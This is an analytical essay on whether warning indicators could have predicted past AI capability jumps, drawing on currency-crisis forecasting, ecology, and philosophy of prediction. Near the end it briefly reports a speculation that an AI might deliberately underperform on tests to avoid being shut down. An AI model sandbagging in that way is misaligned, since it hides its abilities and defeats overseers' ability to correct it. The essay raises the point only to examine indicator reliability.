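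The false-alarm rate averaged 38% (14% to 54%) in the simulations without an acceleration. Ho and colleagues call the method "fairly *ad hoc*" and suggest borrowing from sequential testing, the branch of statistics for data that arrive over time. Real false-alarm rates could well be higher. The simulated trend is straight apart from random noise, whereas the real one included a nearly flat year after GPT-4 that could make ordinary progress look like an acceleration. The rule also missed the acceleration of 2024, staying just below its threshold.

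### How many alarms would be true

The share of true alarms depends on how common jumps are as well as on the rule. Suppose that 10% of periods contain a jump and that a rule catches 90% of jumps, with a false-alarm rate of 38%. The 90% is an assumption, and a generous one. Out of 1,000 periods:

- 100 contain a jump, and the rule gives an alarm in 90 of them.
- 900 contain no jump, and the rule gives an alarm in 342 of them.

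Only 90 of the 432 alarms, about 21%, are true. That share rises to 42% at the lowest false-alarm rate in the simulations (14%) and falls to 16% at the highest (54%). The false-alarm rate would have to be 10% for half of all alarms to be true.

An alarm from such a rule thus roughly doubles the probability of a jump, from 10% to 21%. The absence of an alarm is more informative. Only ten of the 568 periods without an alarm contain a jump, so the probability falls from 10% to less than 2%. That drop depends on the assumed 90% hit rate. If the rule caught half of all jumps, the probability would fall only to about 8%.

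### The precedent of currency crises

Economists have tried to build this kind of warning system for currency crises, in which a country's currency suddenly loses much of its value or the central bank spends heavily to defend it. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, in *Leading indicators of currency crises*, proposed watching several monthly indicators. An indicator gives a signal when it crosses its threshold, and the signal counts as correct if a crisis follows within 24 months.

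Berg and Pattillo (1999), in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, describe how the thresholds work. There were 15 indicators, including the growth of exports, bank lending and foreign reserves. The threshold for each is a percentile of the country's own history. If it is the 80th percentile for lending growth, an alarm goes off in the fifth of months when lending grew fastest. Kaminsky and colleagues chose the percentile that minimised the noise-to-signal ratio:

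noise-to-signal ratio = [B ÷ (B + D)] ÷ [A ÷ (A + C)]

This is the false-alarm rate divided by the hit rate. A ratio of 1 means that alarms are equally common before crises and in quiet times, so the indicator is useless. Below 1, an alarm makes a crisis more likely. The ratio also shows by how much, because

odds of a crisis after an alarm = odds before the alarm ÷ noise-to-signal ratio

In Berg and Pattillo's re-estimation, the best indicator was the deviation of the real exchange rate from its trend, with a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.25. Falling share prices had a ratio of 1.59, which is worse than chance. The AI rule with a 90% hit rate and a 38% false-alarm rate would have a ratio of 0.42, about as good as the better currency indicators. Most of its alarms would still be false because jumps are rare in the example. The odds of a jump are 1 to 9 before an alarm, and dividing them by 0.42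 raises them only to about 1 to 4.

Berg and Pattillo then asked how well the system would have predicted the Asian crisis of 1997, which began in Thailand in July. They set the thresholds using data only up to April 1995, because an analyst in April 1997 could not yet know whether a crisis would follow within two years of any later month. A backtest of AI indicators with a one-year window would likewise have to leave out the latest year of data, which is a serious loss when trends can change within a year.

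The test covered 23 countries over 20 months. A crisis followed within the window in 122 of the 460 country-months (27%). Berg and Pattillo combined the indicators into a single probability of crisis and tried two cut-offs for an alarm.

| | Alarm above 25% | Alarm above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-crisis months with an alarm | 31 of 122 | 5 of 122 |
| Quiet months with an alarm | 52 of 338 | 1 of 338 |
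| Share of alarms that were false | 63% | 17% |
| Noise-to-signal ratio | 0.61 | 0.07 |

At the lower cut-off, a crisis followed 37% of alarms and 24% of months without an alarm. The system did better than guessing, but it missed most pre-crisis months and most of its alarms were false. At the higher cut-off, the noise-to-signal ratio of 0.07 looks excellent, but the system missed 96% of pre-crisis months. An analyst who minimises the ratio without requiring a minimum hit rate can end up with an alarm that almost never goes off.

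The individual forecasts were not very helpful either. Throughout 1996, the estimated risk was below 17% for Thailand and Indonesia but above 30% for Brazil and the Philippines, which had not had a crisis by then.

Two other models did no better than guesswork. One, by Jeffrey Sachs, Aaron Tornell and Andrés Velasco, had explained 69% of the variation in how severely 20 countries suffered after Mexico's crisis of December 1994. Its most successful version explained 5% when applied to 1997. Berg and Pattillo concluded that carefully fitting a small set of crises is not a promising way to predict the next ones. This applies even more strongly to AI, where an analyst has six jumps of different kinds.

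Other economists were more hopeful. Kaminsky (2000) examined 102 financial crises in 20 countries and argued that the Asian crises were not new in kind, since they too struck economies already in distress. In a Federal Reserve paper, *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, Edison found that an extended version of the system anticipated some of the 1997 and 1998 crises fairly well but had several weaknesses. According to *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises*, her later work confirmed that the approach could identify vulnerable countries but gave many false alarms and could not predict exactly when a crisis would come.

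I think the precedent is discouraging for AI, mainly because the economists had far more data. Berg and Pattillo's estimation data contained about 70 crises. If these had been independent, catching all of them would have put the lower bound on the hit rate at about 95%, compared with 54% for catching all six jumps. Even so, the system was only moderately useful on new data.

The months in the currency data are also not independent. Each country contributed 20 months to the test, so the 122 pre-crisis months may come from as few as seven countries, several of which suffered in the same Asian crisis. The statistical tests that favoured the system therefore probably make it look somewhat more reliable than it was.

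### Counting smaller jumps or more benchmarks

An analyst could get more data by lowering the threshold for a jump and counting every model that beats the trend by a few months of progress. The list of cases would also depend less on which advances people remember.

Small jumps are hard to tell from noise. The Epoch Capabilities Index has a 90% prediction interval of ±3.6 points, which equals roughly three months of progress at the recent pace. If the interval is right, about one ordinary model in twenty will score above it by chance, and a low threshold would count each of these as a jump.

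An indicator that predicts small jumps may fail to predict large ones, just as methods that accurately forecast ordinary economic growth missed the 2001 recession. Large jumps may also have different causes. Small jumps in AI often come from a slightly larger model or better data, and success at predicting those is weak evidence that an indicator would predict a jump caused by a new training method.

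Changing the definition can also remove the events that matter most. Jeffrey Frankel and Andrew Rose, who built the third model that Berg and Pattillo tested, defined a crash as a fall of at least 25% in a currency's value over a year, and also required the currency to be falling faster than before by a set margin. The Asian devaluations came so late in 1997 that, in annual data, none of the countries met this definition for that year, so nobody could calculate a hit rate for it.

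The other way to get more data is to treat every benchmark as a separate test. Ho and colleagues used 38 benchmarks, so a single acceleration could produce 38 apparent successes. These would be repeated measurements of the same event, because one new model can raise all the scores at once. Ho and colleagues point out a similar problem within their index. Splitting a benchmark into two of similar difficulty roughly doubles its weight without adding any questions.

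Three measures showed an acceleration in Epoch AI's comparison of growth curves. They are closer to one confirmation than three, because they are concentrated in programming and mathematics, which developers have deliberately worked to improve.

Benchmarks add more information when they change for different reasons. In the 2021 Hypermind contest, for example, the vision results showed that the forecasters' error was specific to language models. A third language test would have been much less useful.

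A backtest could also treat each developer as a separate case, as the economists did with countries. That would give many more histories, including quiet ones. But developers copy each other quickly, as DeepSeek did when it released a reasoning model four months after OpenAI's first. Many of the jumps would also be one company catching up, as much of Anthropic's gain with Mythos Preview was, and an indicator that predicts those jumps well might not help predict jumps at the frontier.

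### Setting the threshold by its costs

The noise-to-signal ratio doesn't take into account how bad each kind of error is. Let M be the damage that a warning would have prevented, and F the cost of responding to a false alarm. If the probability of a jump is p, an alarm is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means when

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If both errors are equally harmful, the best threshold for raising an alarm is a 50% probability of a jump. If a miss does three times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 25%, and if it does nine times as much, to 10%. The best threshold therefore depends on what people will do when the alarm goes off.

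Berg and Pattillo's counts show how much the weighting of errors matters. The table adds up the errors in their test, with each false alarm given a weight of 1.

| Policy | False alarms | Misses | Total cost if a miss costs 1 | If it costs 3 | If it costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never give an alarm | 0 | 122 | 122 | 366 | 1,220 |
| Alarm above 50% | 1 | 117 | 118 | 352 | 1,171 |
| Alarm above 25% | 52 | 91 | 143 | 325 | 962 |
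| Always give an alarm | 338 | 0 | 338 | 338 | 338 |

The 25% cut-off is the least harmful policy only if a miss does between about 2 and 3.1 times as much harm as a false alarm. If a miss is worse than that, staying on guard all the time and ignoring the model would have done less harm. People who fear an AI catastrophe think a miss could be thousands of times worse than a false alarm. For them, a mediocre indicator can't justify relaxing precautions, and permanent precautions are the better choice if people can keep them up.

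The table counts every false alarm as equally harmful, which is unlikely to be true. People may stop responding after the third or fourth one and then ignore a later true alarm. Alarms can also prevent the events they predict. Berg and Pattillo mention that a government might react to a signal in time to avoid a crisis. If an AI developer delayed a risky system because of an alarm, a backtest could count that alarm as false.

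The cost formula requires a best estimate of the indicator's hit rate, not the lower confidence bound. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious 95% bounds can backfire in later decisions and that it is better to be "candid than conservative". It recommends starting from a prior, a probability distribution representing what was known before seeing the data, and using the full range of uncertainty afterwards.

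After four hits in four, the expected hit rate depends considerably on the choice of prior. If every hit rate from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely beforehand, it is 5/6, or 83%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard way to express ignorance, gives 90%. A prior worth one hit and four misses gives 5/9, or 56%. A sceptical prior seems right to me for benchmark scores used as a forewarning, because a score normally can't rise before the advance that raises it.

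The same calculation can guide the response to a particular alarm. In the earlier example, an alarm meant a 21% chance of a jump, or odds of about 0.26 to 1, so a response is worthwhile if it costs less than about a quarter of the damage it would prevent. Checking the data again or testing the newest models more thoroughly would easily meet this condition. Pausing a large training run would meet it only if that prevented damage worth about four times the cost of the pause. It therefore makes sense to set a low threshold for cheap responses and a much higher one for expensive ones.

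## Indicators chosen after the event

A hit rate is informative only if the person who chose the indicator didn't know which jumps it would have to predict, but nearly everyone who proposes an AI indicator today already knows them. Hindsight contamination occurs when someone chooses or builds an indicator using knowledge that came only from the later event. It can affect the choice of indicator, the threshold and time window, the list of events, and the way the measure is constructed.

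The generous count of four hits in six jumps is a good example because it uses different rules for different jumps. For instance, AlexNet counts as a hit because a previously uncompetitive method set a record, while Minerva counts because its score was above a recorded forecast interval. An analyst who may write a new rule for every jump can eventually count all six as hits.

### Perfect records by chance

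Suppose an indicator is unrelated to capability jumps but has a 30% chance of giving an alarm before any particular event. The chance that it gives an alarm before each of four independent events is 0.3⁴ = 0.0081, or 0.8%. If someone had chosen that indicator in advance, such a record would deserve attention.

Now suppose an analyst tries five indicators, each with eight thresholds and five time windows. That makes 200 combinations. If they are independent, the chance that at least one has a perfect record is

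1 − (1 − 0.0081)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.80

On average, 1.6 useless combinations would precede all four events. The analyst could publish one of them and report its four hits accurately, and readers who never hear of the other 199 would think there was only a 0.8% chance of getting that result by luck.

Real combinations are not independent, since a compute threshold of 1.9 gives nearly the same alarms as one of 2. If the 200 behave like 20 independent ones, the chance that at least one has a perfect record falls to 15%, which is still about 18 times the chance for a single rule.

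Widening the window has a similar effect, because it gives a random alarm more time to go off. The table assumes an alarm that goes off at random, once every two years on average.

| Window before the jump | Chance of an alarm in the window | Chance of an alarm before all four jumps |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 22% | 0.2% |
| 1 year | 39% | 2.4% |
| 2 years | 63% | 16% |

In the compute record, whether Megatron-Turing NLG counts as a warning of Minerva depends on the length of the window, and whether the first AlphaGo counts as an outlier depends on the day its comparison window starts. Such choices look like technical details, and an honest analyst can let the known outcome influence them without noticing. For example, an analyst may think a low threshold is obviously unsuitable only because they know it would have given a false alarm in 2014.

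### The prosecutor's fallacy

In *People v. Collins*, a California criminal case, a mathematics instructor testified that a randomly chosen person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the victim's description. The lower courts convicted a suspect who matched, and the state's Supreme Court reversed the decision in 1968. The prosecutor's fallacy is to confuse the probability that an innocent person matches the description with the probability that a person who matches is innocent. The two probabilities differ because, in a city of millions, several people might match.

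*Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) describes a similar mistake in ecology. Ecologists look for statistical signs that a lake, a fishery or a climate system is approaching a sudden change, and they often test these signs on historical cases in which such a change happened. But some systems change suddenly by chance, without any gradual deterioration that a warning sign could detect.

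To see what this does to a test, Boettiger and Hastings simulated an animal population that recovers from small losses but dies out if it falls below a critical size. They kept all conditions constant, so the population was never drifting towards a tipping point. In 266 runs it collapsed anyway, through bad luck. (They give the total number of runs as 20,000 in one place and 1,000 in another. Their statement that about 1% of runs collapsed fits the larger number.)

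They then calculated the variance and autocorrelation (how closely each value resembles the one before) of the population size just before each collapse. Both are standard warning signs, and both rose noticeably more often in the collapsed runs than in a random sample of all runs, even though the same process had produced every run. A population can reach the critical size by chance only through a rapid series of losses, which raises both measures.

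The ecologist John Drake was more hopeful, suggesting that if the signs rise before collapses caused by chance, they might predict those too. Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, replied that the same pattern comes before any large deviation caused by chance. They found it even in a system with a single stable state, which always returns to normal. Someone who sees the signs rise therefore can't tell a coming collapse from a fluctuation that will soon reverse.

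A list of famous AI jumps invites the same error. It can show how often a sign came before a jump, but not how often the sign was followed by one, which is what a forecaster needs to know. The 2011 ImageNet winner used a method called Fisher vectors, and few people remember it now. If Fisher vectors had won again in 2012 by a wide margin, the 2011 win would now look like an obvious precursor.

Promising new methods are common in AI. Suppose that in 60% of all half-years someone publishes a result that would look like a precursor if a jump followed. We would then expect to find precursors before about four of six jumps by chance, which matches the generous count. Finding the true share would require searching the half-years that weren't followed by a jump as thoroughly as people have searched 2011 and 2012. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*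 (2026) makes this kind of comparison for honey bees, asking whether the sign distinguishes colonies that collapse from colonies that survive.

Using famous events creates another difficulty, because the events are not independent of the indicators. AlexNet is famous largely because neural networks kept improving with more data and computation. If they had stalled in 2013, AlexNet might be little known, and fewer people would cite it as a case that training compute should have predicted.

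### Measures built after the models

When METR introduced time horizons in March 2025, its existing tasks were far too hard for early language models. Kwa and colleagues therefore wrote 66 new tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, to measure models from before 2023. In one, the model must pick the shell script from four file names. With these tasks, GPT-2, from 2019, has a time horizon of two seconds.

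METR also had to improvise for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, because OpenAI no longer offered the original models. It tested two later models that OpenAI describes as equivalent and plotted the results at the originals' release dates. The copy of the data in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the substitute for GPT-3.5 to September 2023, 18 months after the date it lists for GPT-3.5 itself. An alarm rule that compares slopes could give different results depending on which date is used.

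The upward trend itself is probably not an artefact. The fitting method doesn't use release dates, so it can't build in a rise over time. Also, without the new short tasks, the pace for 2023 to 2025 is only about 20% faster than the long-run pace.

The size of particular jumps is less certain. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human working time. They found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Extending a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their estimates also predicted success on held-out data better than METR's approach did.

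This affects how large the acceleration of 2024 appears. In METR's original estimates, the best horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 30 minutes for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, almost entirely within the range where Nguyen and Fithian's curve is flat. It doubled about every eight months over that period, then about every three and a half months up to o3. If the earlier gains were as easy as the curve implies, the acceleration was larger when measured by task difficulty than by task length. An analyst choosing between the two measures today already knows which one gives the stronger warning.

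The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has a similar history. It normally leaves out models from before 2023, because few of them have scores on enough benchmarks. For its study of the 2024 acceleration, Epoch AI relaxed its rules and extended the index back to December 2021. It went no further back because only two models from 2019 and 2020 would have qualified. DeepMind's Gopher, from December 2021, scores 104, with an uncertainty interval from 82 to 110. At the pace Epoch AI estimates for those years, this interval spans more than three years of progress. The interval for GPT-5.1, from 2025, is only about three points wide.

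These early models strongly influence the result. Only six of the 17 record-setting models came out before the estimated break of 8 April 2024, and four of those six date from before 2023. Epoch AI reports that its conclusions don't change substantially without the older data. But if those four models are removed and the break stays at the same date, the earlier slope depends on only GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

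Ordinary benchmarks can also exaggerate later progress. Kwa and colleagues point out that HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam were built from questions that the best models of the time got wrong. Those models score badly by design, so some of the next models' improvement may come from how the questions were selected.

### Knowing how it turned out

In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed how hard it is to set aside a known outcome. He gave people a short account of an obscure historical event, such as the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. He told one group nothing about the result and told each of four other groups that a different one of the four outcomes had occurred.

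People who didn't know the result gave a British victory a probability of about 34%, while people who believed the British had won gave it about 57%. People gave an outcome a higher probability when they were told it had happened, even if it hadn't. Being told the outcome also changed which facts they considered relevant, which closely resembles choosing an indicator after the event. In another experiment, Fischhoff asked participants to answer as if they didn't know what had happened, and the bias remained.

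Using language models to make thousands of forecasts as of past dates may not avoid this problem, because the models learn from text written after those dates. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways the answers can reach them. In the simplest, the answer can be deduced from the fact that the question is in the test. Suppose a test held in 2023 contains only settled questions, and one of them asks whether an AI will score above 50% on MATH by 2030. The answer must be yes, because a "no" could not be settled until 2030. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published forecasting set, and at least 10% in another, had answers that could be deduced this way.

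Search engines also leak information about later events, even with a date filter. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic. A human analyst searching 2011 papers for signs that AlexNet was coming has a similar problem, because today's search engines probably rank those papers partly by their later fame.

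A model's stated training cutoff is also an unreliable boundary. A version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 responded that it had no knowledge of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2023. When the prompt said that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date. That answer may have been a guess, since newspapers had discussed the visit in October.

According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), telling a model to ignore later events doesn't work because models can't reliably judge whether a piece of their knowledge dates from before the forecast date. The paper proposes splitting a model's reasoning into separate claims and using only those with a verified date.

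It is also hard to measure how much a model has remembered. The usual check, which *Simulated Ignorance Fails* relied on, compares accuracy on questions settled before and after the training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tried a similar comparison on five leading models, using only questions settled after their cutoffs. None of the models could have memorised the answers, but four still did significantly better on the questions settled earlier. Models legitimately know more about the period near their cutoff, and this can look like memorisation. To separate the two, a tester needs outside evidence, such as a sudden change in accuracy exactly at the cutoff or a comparable model with an earlier one.

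Zhang and Stadie's analysis suggests that AI jumps are about the worst possible subject for such a test. They assume that a remembered outcome pulls the forecast a fraction w of the way towards the truth. The squared error then falls by

honest squared error × w(2 − w)

Suppose that, without any memory of the result, a model would have given Minerva's MATH score a 5% chance, for a squared error of 0.95² ≈ 0.90. A faint memory that puts weight w = 0.3 on the actual outcome raises the forecast to 33.5% and cuts the squared error by 51%. The gain is largest for surprising outcomes that the training text covered well, such as famous capability jumps.

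### Remedies and their limits

Freezing a warning rule before looking at the data prevents an analyst from adjusting it to fit. This is no longer possible for jumps up to 2026, because anyone who writes a rule now has already seen the data. Future tests also need to freeze the measure that the rule uses. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the ECI switched to a new statistical model on 4 November 2026. Epoch AI's *Methodology* now requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% for each AI model, so the set of eligible models can change even if the warning rule's wording stays the same.

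Testing a rule on placebo dates, when no jump occurred, shows how often it succeeds by luck. Ho and colleagues did something similar by simulating steady progress. With real data, a rule might give an alarm in ten of the 28 half-years from 2012 to 2026. If an analyst places six imaginary jumps at random in different half-years, four or more will coincide with an alarm about 10% of the time. Four hits in six would therefore be weak evidence for this rule, even if the analyst had tried no other. The method works less well for signs that an analyst has to search for, because it is hard to search as eagerly before a date when nothing happened.

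An analyst can also choose a rule using three jumps and test it on three others. Of the 200 useless combinations, about five would have a perfect record on the first three jumps. If the analyst tests only one of these, it has a 2.7% chance of passing, but if the analyst tests all five, the chance that at least one passes is about 13%. The larger problem is that the analyst already knows the held-out jumps as well as the first three. The jumps also differ in kind, so a rule that works on jumps that came from new methods could fail on one that came from scale.

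Blinding the analyst could reduce hindsight bias. A colleague removes the names and units from each series, cuts it off at a date that may or may not precede a jump, and asks the analyst whether to raise an alarm. This is feasible for long numerical series. It doesn't work for very short ones, because two unlabelled ImageNet scores give the analyst too little information to judge, or for well-known papers, such as the one that introduced dropout, because the analyst would recognise the content.

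Finance has gone furthest in penalising repeated trials, because it is cheap to test thousands of trading strategies on old prices. In *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2014), David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado ask how good the best of N worthless strategies should look. They measure a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, its average return above a safe investment divided by the variability of that return. The best ratio one should expect by chance is approximately

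s × [(1 − γ) × z(1 − 1/N) + γ × z(1 − 1/(N × e))]

where s is the standard deviation of the ratios across all trials, z(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it, γ is about 0.577 and e about 2.718. For 200 independent trials this gives 2.8 × s. An investor should be impressed only by a strategy that clearly beats that level.

For alarm rules, the simplest penalty is to divide the accepted risk of a chance success by the number of rules tried. Suppose that risk is 5% and a rule has a 30% chance of predicting each jump by luck. A single rule then needs three hits in three jumps, because 0.3³ is 2.7%. The best of 200 rules must meet a threshold of 0.025%, which takes seven hits in seven, because 0.3⁷ is about 0.022%. At the recent rate of six jumps in fourteen years, it would take more than nine years to observe the four additional jumps.

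Any such penalty depends on the number of trials, which nobody knows. An analyst may remember running 20 tests but not the charts dismissed at a glance, and other people have already discarded indicators that the analyst never considered. Even when a search is well documented, the right penalty is hard to determine. Epoch AI tried 5,000 possible dates for the 2024 break, most of them almost equivalent. Its comparison favoured two lines over one by a factor of 5.7 after a standard penalty for the extra parameters. That is moderate support, and the factor is probably a little too high, because a break placed wherever it fits best will also fit some of the noise.

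Publishing the rule before the next release avoids most of these difficulties. The AI Security Institute published its cybersecurity trend in February 2026, before the release of the models that exceeded it, so nobody can suspect the institute of choosing the trend to fit them. Readers can't be as sure about Yudkowsky's remark about Go, because it was private. Publication doesn't reduce the number of trials, however. If 200 people each publish an independent rule with a 30% chance of a lucky hit on each jump, there is again an 80% chance that at least one rule precedes all of the next four jumps, making its author look far-sighted. Readers could adjust for this only if a public register also kept the other 199 rules.

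## What success on past jumps shows about unprecedented events

Suppose an alarm rule passes every check against hindsight. Its author published it in advance and tried no others, and it gave an alarm before each of the next four jumps. People would naturally want to use it to watch for something that has never happened, such as AI research carried out wholly by AI. Their reasoning would be:

1. The indicator gave an alarm before each past jump.
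2. It will therefore give an alarm before future jumps of the same kind.
3. It will therefore also give an alarm before an event of a new kind.

If an indicator predicted past jumps, we can infer by ordinary sampling that it will predict similar ones, and each additional success strengthens that inference. To infer that it will also predict a new kind of event, we have to assume that whatever linked it to past jumps will link it to the new event too. Past successes are little evidence for that assumption.

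### A worked example

A good indicator might give an alarm before 90% of jumps, while a useless one might give an alarm 38% of the time whether or not a jump is coming. The 38% is the average false-alarm rate of Ho and colleagues' rule in simulations. The chance of four hits in a row is 0.9⁴ = 0.656 for the good indicator and 0.38⁴ = 0.021 for the useless one, so four hits are about 31 times as likely if the indicator is good. Someone who started with even odds should now be 97% sure that it is good.

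Now let t be the probability that the relation carries over to the new event, and assume that otherwise the indicator is useless for it. Even if the indicator is certainly good for ordinary jumps, the chance of an alarm before the new event is only

t × 0.90 + (1 − t) × 0.38

which is 64% if t is 50%. The table starts from even odds that the indicator is good.

| Hits in a row | Chance of an alarm before a similar jump | Before the new event, if t = 20% | If t = 50% | If t = 80% |
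|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 43% | 51% | 59% |
| 4 | 88% | 48% | 63% | 78% |
| 10 | 90% | 48% | 64% | 80% |

Adding six hits to the first four changes almost nothing, whereas raising t from 50% to 80% adds about 15 points. However many past hits there are, determining t also requires other evidence, such as an explanation of why the indicator precedes jumps.

Doubt about t weakens the absence of an alarm as evidence more than it weakens an alarm. Suppose again that 10% of periods contain the event. With a 90% hit rate, an alarm raises the event's probability to 21%, and no alarm lowers it to less than 2%. With a 64% hit rate, the figures are 16% and 6%, so an alarm is still a reason to look closer, but its absence is much less reassuring.

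### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether it matters that a theory came before the evidence for it. In their terms, a theory predicts a piece of evidence if the theorist didn't use it to build the theory, and accommodates it otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) uses "predictivism" for the view that predicted evidence supports a theory more strongly. William Whewell held that a theory couldn't predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes were suited to "impress the ignorant vulgar".

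A thought experiment by Patrick Maher makes predictivism seem obvious. One person watches 99 coin tosses, records the results, and then guesses the hundredth. Another predicts all 100 results before the first toss and gets the first 99 right. Their lists are identical and so is the evidence, but the predictor's guess about the last toss is far more credible. Hardly anyone gets 99 tosses right by luck, so the predictor probably has a method that works.

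Marc Lange changed the example so that the tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails. Both people's guesses about the last toss then seem about equally good, because anyone can see the pattern. Lange concluded that the real danger is an arbitrary conjunction, a set of unconnected claims in which confirming one gives no support to the others. The generous count of four hits in six AI jumps has this defect because it uses a different rule for each jump. The success of the AlexNet rule is no reason to trust the Minerva rule, let alone to expect another rule to warn of automated research. A single rule with a known reason for working would be better evidence, even if its author had found it in old data.

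In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober (2004) suggest that accommodation, or fitting a theory to known data, is a defective method only when it doesn't guard against overfitting. A theory is overfitted when it fits the noise in the data as well as the pattern. They imagine two scientists. Penny builds a theory from part of the data and predicts the rest accurately, while Annie sees all the data before building hers. If outsiders don't know what the theories are or how the scientists built them, Penny's success is a reason to trust her theory more, because it is evidence that she didn't overfit.

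Outsiders who can inspect both theories don't need this clue. They can estimate how well each will predict new data with the Akaike criterion:

score = ln Pr(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters. Suppose a straight line with two parameters has a log-likelihood of −20, and a curve with six parameters fits better, at −17. The line scores −22 and the curve −23, so the line should predict slightly better despite its worse fit. If Penny's and Annie's theories can be compared by their scores in this way, it no longer matters who predicted what.

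The opposing view is that only the logical relation between theory and evidence counts. John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have other grounds for it, and that those grounds provide the extra support. In his view, a lucky guess is no better supported because it was made before the data were seen. Colin Howson gave the example of an urn with an unknown share of black tickets. Someone who estimates the share from many draws has fitted the estimate to evidence already seen, but the estimate is still very well supported.

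John Worrall's version of the logical view is the easiest to apply to alarm rules. He divides a theory into a core claim and the free parameters it leaves open. Evidence needed to set a parameter supports the resulting version of the theory only if the core has independent support. In the compute rule, the core claim is that unusually large training runs precede jumps, and the threshold is a free parameter. An analyst who lowers the threshold from 2 to 1.9 so that GPT-3 counts as an outlier has used GPT-3 to set the parameter, so GPT-3 does not support the core claim.

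The same threshold would be suspicious on Hitchcock and Sober's account for a different reason: readers can't tell how many thresholds the analyst tried. A complete log of the search would remove most of that suspicion, but it wouldn't show that the threshold will work for a new kind of event. A rule can be free of overfitting and still depend on a cause that won't operate next time. Keynes's question about the other grounds for a hypothesis is therefore more useful for an unprecedented event.

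On both accounts, analysts have good reason to be honest about which evidence came first. *State of the field* discusses a scientist who pretends to have predicted results she had already gathered, and suggests that people object because she claims more support for her theory than she has. An analyst who presents a backtested rule as though it had given a warning at the time also claims more support for the rule than it has.

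Public predictions also have a weakness, because the people who make them want them to come true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* (Dellsén 2025) argues that scientists are less likely to have manipulated or fabricated data that their theory was built to fit than data that it predicted. With AI indicators, the more realistic worry is that forecasters choose whichever measurement method confirms their forecast, so it is better for someone else to decide whether an alarm occurred.

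### Why the relation may fail

The most basic reason an indicator that worked on past jumps might fail on an unprecedented one is that something new is driving progress. Past trends all reflect the speed of human researchers. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts Yudkowsky's argument against Ray Kurzweil, who expected transistor density to keep doubling every 18 months even after superintelligence arrived. Yudkowsky argued that minds running a million times as fast as human ones would do 18 months of human thinking in 47 seconds, so there is no reason to expect the next doubling to take another 18 months. According to the essay, though, other inputs would soon become the bottleneck.

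An indicator that tracks chip purchases or training compute could miss progress that comes from faster research. METR attributes Anthropic's recent acceleration mostly to the use of AI in research rather than to more compute, so that acceleration may already be a mild example.

Developers can also break the relation by training towards the indicator. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that optimisation pressure and contamination (test questions that end up in the training data) quickly degrade benchmarks. If a developer trains a model on tasks that resemble a benchmark, the score can rise much more than general ability, which produces false alarms. Misses also become more likely, because skills that no benchmark covers can improve unnoticed.

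When developers use models internally before releasing them, public indicators lag behind, and the lag matters more when progress is faster. If capability doubles every four months and a developer uses each model internally for four months before release, outsiders are one doubling behind. If automated research shortens the doubling time to one month and the delay stays the same, they are four doublings behind, a factor of 16. The public indicator would still measure released models correctly, but its alarm could come after the event. It would then be worse than the useless indicator in the worked example. If the alarm never came in time when the relation failed, the 64% chance of an alarm would fall to 45%.

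Yudkowsky also suggests, more speculatively, that an AI could deliberately do badly on tests if it expected people to shut it down once they knew its abilities. The indicator would then show slow progress just before the most important jump. AlexNet and AlphaGo could not have done this, so backtesting on them gives no evidence about how likely it is.

### Past changes of method as tests of transfer

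The best reply to these doubts is that AI has already changed its methods several times. Progress came first from networks trained on labelled pictures, then from programs that played against themselves, language models trained on huge amounts of text, and reinforcement learning on checkable problems. An indicator that kept working through these changes would have passed some tests of transfer. If it had faced three such changes and worked through all three, and every success rate had seemed equally likely beforehand, the estimate of t for the next change would be (3 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2) = 80%.

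No indicator has a record of predicting jumps across changes of method. The compute rule missed the reasoning models, and the rule about a previously uncompetitive method setting a record doesn't obviously apply to GPT-3. Only detection worked well across methods, because scores on the task itself usually showed a jump in level at once, whatever method had produced it. Past changes of method are therefore good evidence that people will notice the next jump once its results are public, but not that they will predict it.

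Changes of method have also overturned forecasts about which tasks AI could do. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) gives several examples. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne assumed that computers could perform only tasks that programmers could write explicit rules for, and deep learning soon proved them wrong. Economists then described AI as a technology for making cheap predictions, just before models that generate text and pictures became important. A 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could do omitted programming, mathematics and question answering.

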